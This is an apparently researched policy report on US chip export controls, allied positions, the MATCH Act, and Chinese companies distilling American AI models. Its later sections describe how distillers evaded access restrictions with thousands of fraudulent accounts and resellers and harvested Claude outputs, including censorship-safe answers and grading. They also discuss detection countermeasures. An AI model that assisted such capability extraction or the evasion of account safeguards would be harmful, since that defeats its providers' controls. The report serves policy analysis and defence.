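According to IO+, Chinese factories probably have more than 300 DUV lithography machines running. Some of them can't print the finest layers, and many make memory or ordinary chips. Even so, a complete ban on new sales would probably leave Huawei's supplier SMIC with enough machines for its AI chips, as long as it could keep them working. The ban would do more to hold back new factories, including memory factories.

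### The controls on machines and their gaps

The oldest of these controls, on EUV machines, has the best record. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party credits that decision with keeping China from producing 5-nanometre chips at scale. But EUV machines were unusually easy to restrict, because only ASML made them and it had no existing EUV business in China to lose.

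Controls on other machines came later and are narrower. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands limited sales of some DUV machines in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Many important machines can still go to any Chinese factory that the rules don't single out.

Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment while they could. The House Select Committee found that they spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from foreign suppliers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. According to IO+, Chinese buyers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

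Much of this equipment makes legal, ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the totals are a poor measure of how much AI hardware China can produce. It is more telling that five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the big toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

#### Rules for particular factories

The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress is considering, would apply its restrictions on chipmaking equipment to whole companies rather than individual factories. This is partly because its sponsors worry that firms such as SMIC and the memory maker CXMT could order equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

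American officials would have trouble noticing the move. To inspect a machine, they need Beijing's permission, which may take months, and Chinese security staff escort them during the visit.

New factories create a similar problem, because a plant may have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced. When the House Select Committee reported in 2026, the Chinese foundry Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, but it was not on the Entity List and allied governments had not restricted it.

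A countrywide rule means no one has to guess what each factory will make. But it also covers factories that make ordinary chips, which raises the cost to toolmakers and gives those factories a reason to try Chinese machines.

#### Servicing and spare parts

Chipmaking machines need constant attention. Engineers stationed at the factory calibrate them, replace worn parts and install software. US rules bar American toolmakers such as KLA and Lam Research from doing this work in advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do it, even for machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

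Servicing is probably the most important gap in the controls in the near term, because China already has enough machines for its AI chips. Some experts ChinaTalk cites think the restricted machines would all stop working within a year without service.

That seems too optimistic from Washington's point of view. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could work for the factories directly if their employers had to leave. Parts are harder to replace. A DUV machine's laser wears out, for example, and the usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised suppliers already sell parts for many machines.

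The House Select Committee cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories were improving older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. A service ban would therefore be more likely to lower output and yields than to stop production. The size of the drop would depend heavily on whether the ban also covered parts from other suppliers.

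#### Components for Chinese toolmakers

China also has its own toolmakers, such as Naura and AMEC, which buy foreign components. These include electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with electric charge, and the radio-frequency generators that power etching machines. If Chinese toolmakers can buy these components freely, export controls on finished machines help them win customers without making their own machines harder to build.

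The value of a component ban differs by machine. The House Select Committee judges that Chinese suppliers lag in most of the equipment needed for leading chips, while ChinaTalk considers their etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level needed for advanced production. Deposition machines lay down the thin films that etching machines cut into. Both sources agree that China depends heavily on foreign lithography. China's workaround for lithography, repeated exposures, requires a lot of extra etching and deposition, so it relies most on the machines that Chinese companies build best.

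### Limiting memory

BIS began restricting HBM in December 2024. The rule covers memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. A typical HBM3 stack has about 7.4, since it moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres. The restriction also applies to Korean-made HBM, through the foreign direct product rule.

Chinese firms anticipated the rule and stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If Huawei uses up its share during 2026, as Epoch AI expects, the rule will have taken about two years to have its full effect, even though Huawei could not make the memory itself.

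BIS could have shortened the delay by preparing the rule more quietly and putting it into force the day it was announced. That is harder when other governments have to agree first. Samsung and SK Hynix could also have reported unusual Chinese orders, but they would have needed a reason to turn down the business.

The United States now has three places to apply pressure, one of which is the memory itself. Smuggling is the main worry because HBM is small and valuable. Two Samsung distributors are under suspicion, so BIS should probably watch the companies between the memory maker and the chip designer. The rule also treats memory already packaged with a processor as part of the chip, so a buyer could order a weak processor that needs no licence, with HBM attached, and remove the memory. BIS could prevent this by asking why a weak processor needs so much bandwidth.

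The second is the equipment CXMT uses. If a shortage of machines held CXMT at its 2026 volume, then at the same yield it would make less than a third of the HBM that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028. Inspection machines also matter, because CXMT needs to find out why so much of its HBM is defective. KLA, an American company, is one of the main suppliers.

Unlike a ban on foreign HBM, controls on CXMT's equipment would also limit the slower memory that Huawei uses in its Ascend 950PR. But the controls would take longer to work. CXMT is also a large maker of ordinary computer memory, so restricting it would reduce supply when memory is already scarce and expensive, and American buyers of phones and computers might pay more.

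The last, packaging, looks like the weakest of the three because Huawei has already built hundreds of thousands of Ascends that combine processors with HBM. A ban on packaging machines might still keep Chinese firms from adopting newer methods, which Huawei will need to fit more silicon into each package.

### Chips ordered from foreign foundries

A Chinese chip designer doesn't need advanced machines in China if a foreign factory will make its chips. Huawei got around the 2020 foundry ban this way, and in October 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made processor die inside its Ascend 910B.

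The Chinese design company Sophgo ordered the processor dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products, but they ended up with Huawei. TSMC made nearly three million, according to the House Select Committee. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, close to the 1.6 million that China's stockpile of foreign HBM could supply. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and stopped working with other customers that raised similar concerns.

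BIS issued the foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025. Before then, a foundry could largely rely on what a designer told it about a chip. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The foundry then needs a licence to supply such a chip to a Chinese customer unless it can overcome the presumption.

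One way to overcome it was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the number without trusting the designer, by multiplying the silicon's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a typical density for a 7-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres. Chips without HBM could qualify under separate, looser limits.

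The House Select Committee called this "a fundamental flaw". It argued that a designer could stay just under the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get a chip more powerful than the export rules allow. Huawei's 950PR, which has no HBM, strengthens the objection about HBM. The committee wanted Congress to have BIS remove both exceptions and approve legitimate designers faster.

BIS took a partial step in November 2026 with a new rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule narrows how foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption for designers without approval. The remaining options depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based.

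This should make a repeat of the Sophgo case harder, because Sophgo was openly Chinese. It will help less against a design company registered in Singapore with a hidden Chinese owner, a problem cloud providers also face. But TSMC can at least examine what it is making. An unknown company that orders hundreds of thousands of large AI dies ought to have customers, software and a data-centre business, and a foundry can ask for evidence of them before it starts production.

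Much of the burden falls on legitimate Chinese chip designers. A company that designs car chips may lose access to TSMC while it waits for approval, or move its orders to SMIC. Those orders would give SMIC money and experience, but they would also compete with Huawei's orders for space in SMIC's factories.

### What each ally controls and stands to lose

The United States can't close these gaps alone. The companies that matter most outside it are in four places:

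| Place | What its companies supply | What they lose from tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV and DUV lithography machines | Chinese sales and service work |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition machines, lithography machines from Canon and Nikon, and Gigaphoton's lasers | Chinese sales and service work |
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM, from SK Hynix and Samsung | Chinese memory sales, and possibly supplies for their own factories in China |
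| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging | Orders from Chinese chip designers |

These governments also have their own export controls. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025. The Dutch and Japanese controls each cover less than the American ones.

South Korea probably has the least to lose from restrictions on memory at present. The House Select Committee reports that all three big HBM makers have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds their supply. They can therefore sell to American customers whatever they don't sell to China, though this would change if the shortage ended. Taiwan is in a similar position while TSMC's best production lines are full.

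The Netherlands has more at stake. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025 and had total sales of €32.7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Nearly a third of its revenue that year came from China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML has told investors to expect that share to be about 20% in 2026.

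The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15% to 21% of the company's total 2025 sales. But Morningstar expected other customers to buy most of the machines because demand is so strong. Service work is harder to redirect, since a machine in Shanghai can only be serviced there. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

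ChinaTalk says servicing machines in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That can't be right for ASML, since the $1.5 billion it earns from this servicing is only about 4% of its 2025 sales. Closing the service gap would therefore cost the Dutch less than the 25% figure implies, and perhaps less than a countrywide ban on new DUV machines.

#### Persuasion or compulsion

Washington can keep trying to persuade these governments, or it can extend its own law to their companies with the foreign direct product rule. Nearly every advanced machine contains American technology. ASML's machines, for example, use lasers that Cymer makes in California, so the United States could also restrict the components that ASML buys.

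Persuading the Dutch government to restrict exports worked for EUV machines. It also makes enforcement easier, because Dutch customs officers and courts enforce a Dutch rule, and Dutch officials know ASML's business better than BIS does. But persuasion is slow. The United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan since the Biden administration, and Dutch and Japanese companies still service machines in advanced Chinese factories.

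Compulsion is faster in theory, but the most severe penalty, cutting ASML off from American technology, would be hard to carry out because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron all depend on ASML's machines. Chinese officials and the Dutch both know this, so fines or limits on particular components are more believable threats.

ChinaTalk compares the choice to the Reagan administration's 1982 order that American companies and their European subsidiaries stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the risk is smaller this time, because the talks have gone on for years and allies would lose sales rather than energy supplies. The Netherlands' national security is probably less at risk, but ASML is Europe's largest technology company, and European governments may not see its sales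 as an ordinary commercial matter.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act combines the two approaches by giving allies a deadline. Members of both parties introduced it on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

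The bill's two main parts would restrict certain machines everywhere in China, whoever the buyer is, and all sales and servicing for particular chipmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original version named five companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, and covered DUV immersion machines across the country. An early amendment dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes in memory chips.

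Lawmakers changed the terms several times during 2026:

| | April bill | June amendment | December compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines restricted throughout China | DUV immersion machines | Key machines that China can't make well in large numbers | Several advanced machines that China can still buy |
| Time for allies to adopt similar controls | 150 days | 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 | 150 days |
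| Servicing at advanced factories | Licences required, with a policy of denial | Licences required | US permission required |

The policy of denial comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026). The middle column describes the draft in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* by the bill's House sponsor, Baumgartner (2026). The draft explains in the most detail how compulsion would work.

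Within 90 days of the law taking effect, the Commerce and State Departments would have to identify the key machines and factories, while also seeking agreement from allies. By day 240, they would either certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. Commerce would then have to apply American controls to the machines that the listed countries export.

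US export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small amount of American content, but Baumgartner's draft would cover products with any at all. It would also cover foreign machines that contain chips made with American technology, which includes almost any machine with electronics.

Other parts of the draft are less strict. The United States could lift its controls for a country that adopted its own, and would restore them if that country weakened its rules. The countrywide rules would exempt factories in China that non-Chinese companies already own, including the Korean memory makers' plants. The whole section would expire after five years, so Beijing could wait for it to end, whereas ChinaTalk had described the original bill as making American tool controls "almost immutable".

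#### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act gained support in the autumn after revelations about Nvidia chips reaching China. In early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027.

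The text of the defence bill, released that day, includes the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who considers this version of the act softer than the original. He says it would still stop companies from using American technology in several critical machines that China can buy today. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House had not voted on it as of December 9.

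#### The objections

The Dutch government objects most strongly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to settle export restrictions through consultation.

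The sponsors reply that the present arrangement hurts American companies. US restrictions are tighter than allied ones, so Lam Research and KLA lose business that Tokyo Electron and ASML can keep. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* says the status quo "puts American companies last". If allies matched US controls, that disadvantage would end, and Chinese factories could no longer replace an American supplier with a Japanese one.

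ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, thinks Beijing will use ASML's machines to build a rival industry anyway. Each is right about some of the equipment. A Chinese factory that can't buy a foreign etching machine can often buy a Chinese one, so a ban gives Naura or AMEC a customer and a chance to improve. No Chinese company makes a comparable immersion machine, so a ban on those creates demand that Chinese suppliers can't meet soon. The June draft's test is whether China can make a machine in volume and at similar quality, which is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of equipment.

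Critics also warn that ending service could encourage Chinese firms to take ASML's machines apart and copy them. Factories have good reason not to do this while they rely on ASML's engineers, but not if the engineers leave. However, copying optics and lasers of this quality takes more than seeing how they fit together, and China has had DUV machines to study for years.

ASML could also break one country's rules whatever it decides about its Chinese service contracts. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, according to IO+.

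#### What the bill could achieve

The December compromise's terms on servicing may matter more than its list of machines. A ban would force ASML to leave China's advanced factories, while a licence requirement lets BIS approve all servicing, refuse it all or allow only basic safety work. This discretion gives a president something to bargain with, and it lets BIS tighten the rules gradually to see how well Chinese engineers cope. But Congress wrote the bill largely because it didn't trust the administration with such choices, and the approvals of H200 sales in 2026 show how freely BIS may grant licences.

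A second problem is that the deadline for allies gives China time to buy more DUV machines. China spent more than $13 billion on them in a little over two years, or about $500 million a month. At that rate it could spend another $2.4 billion in 150 days, or $3.8 billion in 240. It has known about the bill since April, so by the time a 150-day deadline expired it would have had more than a year to prepare. Chinese firms would probably use that time to stockpile machines, as they did with HBM.

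Congress could reduce the rush by asking allies to freeze new orders, or at least cap deliveries at the previous year's level, during negotiations. The Dutch and Japanese might accept a freeze on a few machines more readily than a permanent rule written in Washington. They might also agree to stop servicing machines at factories known to make advanced chips. That would cost ASML far less than losing the whole Chinese market, and it would limit Huawei's production sooner than a ban on new machines would.

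## Limiting access to American data and model outputs

The United States can restrict lithography machines because one company makes the best ones and nobody can copy them quickly. Data is harder to hold back, since anyone who has it can make another copy. "Access to American data" can also mean several things, and China's position differs for each:

| Kind of data | Is China short of it? | Can the United States withhold it? |
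|---|---|---|
| Text and code for training | Not in general, though good specialist material is scarce | Hardly, because most of it is public |
| Sensitive records about Americans | Yes, but general-purpose models don't need them | It can stop legal sales, but not theft |
| Outputs of American models | Yes, while its own models are weaker | Partly, because American companies sell them to millions of customers |

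### Text and code for training

The argument that Chinese developers lack training text rests partly on how little of the open web is in Chinese. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that developers everywhere use, are in English, and only about 5% are in Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write sits inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't collect it. Censorship shrinks the supply further. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, developers must reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that in China includes much political content. Hospitals, ministries and state companies also hold valuable records, but each keeps its own and has little to gain by sharing.

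Chinese developers' own figures don't suggest much of a shortage of training data. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 119 languages. Meta had reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3 a year earlier. DeepSeek assembled 8.1 trillion tokens for its V2 model in 2024, with 12% more Chinese than English, so even Chinese text was not especially hard to find.

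Censorship also limits China's training data less than it might, because a developer can train on foreign text and then teach the model what to avoid. DeepSeek seems to have used an American model for the second step. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek accounts asking Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably as training material.

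Developers can also generate training text with AI models. Alibaba used older Qwen models to extract text from scanned documents and to write extra examples in mathematics and programming. Synthetic data works best in subjects like these, where a computer can check the answers. It is less useful for medicine or engineering, where the older model may never have learned the facts.

China's government is trying to fill those gaps by getting institutions to share data. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, reported that China had more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" by mid-2025, totalling over 400 petabytes. At four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would take up about 0.15 petabytes. Most of the 400 petabytes must therefore be something other than text, such as video, scans or sensor readings. The total is also a poor measure of how much the data would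 improve a model.

Washington could do little about training text even if the shortage were worse. A Chinese company can download the public web from a server in any country, and closing American sites to foreign readers would hurt American researchers as well. Made-to-order training material is a more realistic target. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists "bought RL environments" among the things Chinese developers get from the United States. These are sets of automatically graded practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. Experts need a long time to write them, and a limited number of companies sell them, so BIS could at least find out who is buying.

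### Sensitive records about Americans

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule has been in force since April 8, 2025. It restricts deals that would give China and five other countries large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The threshold depends on the type of data:

| Data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
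| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a phone's advertising ID | 100,000 people |

American companies may not sell or license data above these thresholds to Chinese buyers, even if they remove the names or encrypt the files. Companies that follow federal security requirements may still give Chinese suppliers, employees and investors access to the data, unless it is bulk genomic data. These restrictions apply to any amount of data about government staff or sensitive government sites.

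Congress had already passed a law on data brokers, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. It covers only companies that sell records they did not collect from the people described in them. But it applies to sales of any size, and it treats a buyer as foreign-controlled at 20% foreign ownership, compared with 50% under the Justice Department's rule.

Neither measure does much to limit AI development. Training a language model takes trillions of tokens of varied text, and 10,000 American medical files would add almost nothing. China can also collect records from its own 1.4 billion people. The main exceptions are two narrow kinds of data, genomes and faces. American genomes come from people of more varied ancestry than Chinese ones, which helps in developing medical AI, and a face-recognition system meant for use abroad needs to be trained on foreign faces.

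The better case for the rules is that AI makes stolen or purchased records more dangerous. An intelligence service can use AI to search location trails, debts and medical histories for people it could blackmail. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned Congress's US-China commission that some people now also store verbatim copies of everything they discuss with AI systems, including things they might otherwise tell only a therapist (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

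He also said that China buys compiled data from vendors. These laws address that trade but not theft, and the past thefts he lists include the Equifax records, which covered about half of all Americans. Privacy and counter-intelligence are therefore the right grounds for judging the rules, including the burden they place on hospitals and drug companies that work with Chinese partners.

In one example in the Justice Department's rule, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health records, and the chatbot can repeat them when prompted. Selling Chinese customers access to that chatbot counts as selling them the records.

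### How distillation saves compute

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the one that learns from it the "student". Besides answering questions, the teacher can write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Training on another model's outputs saves money mainly by reducing the search for good examples. Suppose a student model learning by trial and error solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer has to pay for all 100. A teacher model that usually succeeds produces a worked solution in one or two attempts, and the developer can reuse it for every later model. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction this way to Reuters, whose investigation appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

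The investigation describes a project from November 2024 that is small enough to put numbers on. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. A common estimate of the compute needed for training is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

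Alibaba originally trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. If each of the university's examples was 2,000 tokens long, the two stages compare like this:

Original training: 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

One pass of distillation: 6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million ≈ 9.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

One H200 running at 40% of its peak speed would need more than 600 years to do the original training and about six and a half hours to do the distillation.

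Distillation reduces the compute that a Chinese company needs to catch up, but the company still depends on chips for most of the work. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* gives the common view that distillation doesn't need the restricted chips, because somebody else has already paid for the expensive part. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation does need advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for controlling them. TechRadar is right about the last stage, which even a small laboratory can afford. But the student in the Shanghai project was already a capable model, and making it took the 600 chip-years of ordinary training.

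A small specialised model, by contrast, can run on modest hardware, which is why distillation worries officials who care most about military use. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, analysed more than 60 Chinese papers on using American models to train defence systems. He thinks the most valuable thing to copy is the reasoning behind an answer, which is much harder to teach than the answer itself.

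### The accusations and the evidence

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

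The agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi series. They accused Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were more careful about Beijing's part, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

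They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That data may have cost very little. Anthropic traced just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, which would have cost about $4,500, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens. DeepSeek allegedly used many other models too, but the larger omission is the cost of the research that American companies had paid for and that those answers replaced. DeepSeek had not presented the $5.6 million as its full cost, since the figure excluded its own earlier experiments.

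#### What the American laboratories found

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies partly through IP addresses and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

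OpenAI made a similar report to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs (Just Security). Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries (Lawfare). By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). This was about twelve times the February figure, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

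These companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported chip controls, so both have reasons to present distillation as a serious threat. Outsiders can't check their logs. The Reuters investigation is more independent because it draws on over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents clearly show that distillation of American models is common in China. They are much weaker evidence of campaigns involving millions of exchanges, because no company would describe such a campaign in a paper.

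#### China's defence

When US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called it a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI progress.

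The Chinese officials were right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and AI companies routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. Borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. But Moonshot lets anyone download its models for free, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Creating thousands of fake accounts to get round that policy is different from downloading a public file, even if the training step is the same.

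### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and that the lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives the nine-month figure. By these estimates, losing distillation could add three to six months to the lag.

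That estimate fits neither side's account very well. If distillation were the core of DeepSeek's strategy, losing it should set the company back by more than half a year. But distillation would still be closing a third to two-thirds of a nine-month gap, so it matters more than "one factor" suggests. The estimate reached the press second-hand, and it covers only the effect of losing distillation from now on. DeepSeek would keep what its models had already learned from American ones, so distillation's past contribution could be larger.

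American defences appeared to be having an effect by November. Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on renting chips could delay GLM-5.5 further. Z.AI responded by releasing GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times larger. If so, engineering can make up some of the lost ground.

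Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code, the best closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a paying customer or a distiller might never have seen these abilities. Refusing dangerous requests may therefore prevent an ability from being copied as well as misused.

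### Making distillation harder

American companies and the government have four main options: check who their customers are, share warnings, blacklist the Chinese companies, or change the law. None can stop distillation completely, because a model is useful to distillers for the same reasons it is useful to honest customers.

#### Identity checks and detection

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, the groups that distillers most often impersonated. But Chinese companies can go through resellers, which mix the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

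The accounts are hard to spot individually. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. Companies therefore look for coordination, such as many accounts sending variations of the same question. Even a good detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 20,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 19,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so about one in three flagged accounts would be honest.

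One of the agencies' recommendations is that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. This could do real harm at a hospital or a bank. Asking suspicious customers for more identification, or limiting how much they can use the model, would be fairer, but it would also alert the distillers.

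Account checks can't stop all distillation. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. And if even one Chinese company succeeds and releases its model openly, its rivals can distil that model without contacting an American company.

#### Shared alerts

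Sharing warnings among providers costs little and makes blocks far more effective, because operators automatically switch to another route when one provider blocks their campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Fudan University. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised that the government would share information and help companies work together, but Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by these commitments.

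The system depends most on cloud companies and resellers, which see customer details that the AI developer doesn't. They earn money from heavy users, so they have less reason to turn them away. Developers could require resellers to keep identity records and drop those that refuse. Lohn wants CISA and the NSA to help coordinate the warnings, but he says CISA is understaffed after layoffs.

#### Blacklisting

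BIS could put the accused companies on its Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China has since threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

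Blacklisting DeepSeek would do little to stop it distilling American models. DeepSeek already can't lawfully import the best chips without a licence, and another prohibition won't deter a company that uses fake accounts. The threat should matter more to companies that still want something from the US government. BIS had cleared Alibaba to buy H200s by May 2026, four months before three other agencies accused it of distilling American models. BIS could make future licences depend on Alibaba stopping, which would give the company a reason to comply and would be easier to reverse than a blacklisting.

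#### New law

American AI companies' terms of service restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models, but breaking those terms isn't a crime in itself. Lohn considers it uncertain whether existing laws on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage cover distillation. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants the government to treat distillation as industrial espionage, though it concedes that current law doesn't always clearly cover it.

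In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to make the practice more clearly illegal. Lohn thinks it "might not have the teeth" its title suggests. Even a stronger law would be hard to enforce against engineers in Beijing, but it would help prosecutors pursue resellers in Singapore or California.

The offence is hard to define because researchers and American companies also train models on the outputs of other models, and a broad ban would catch them. A ban would also be hard to reconcile with American developers' own position in court, where authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Congress could avoid most of these problems by prohibiting the deception, such as creating false accounts or reselling access to customers the developer has barred, rather than the training.

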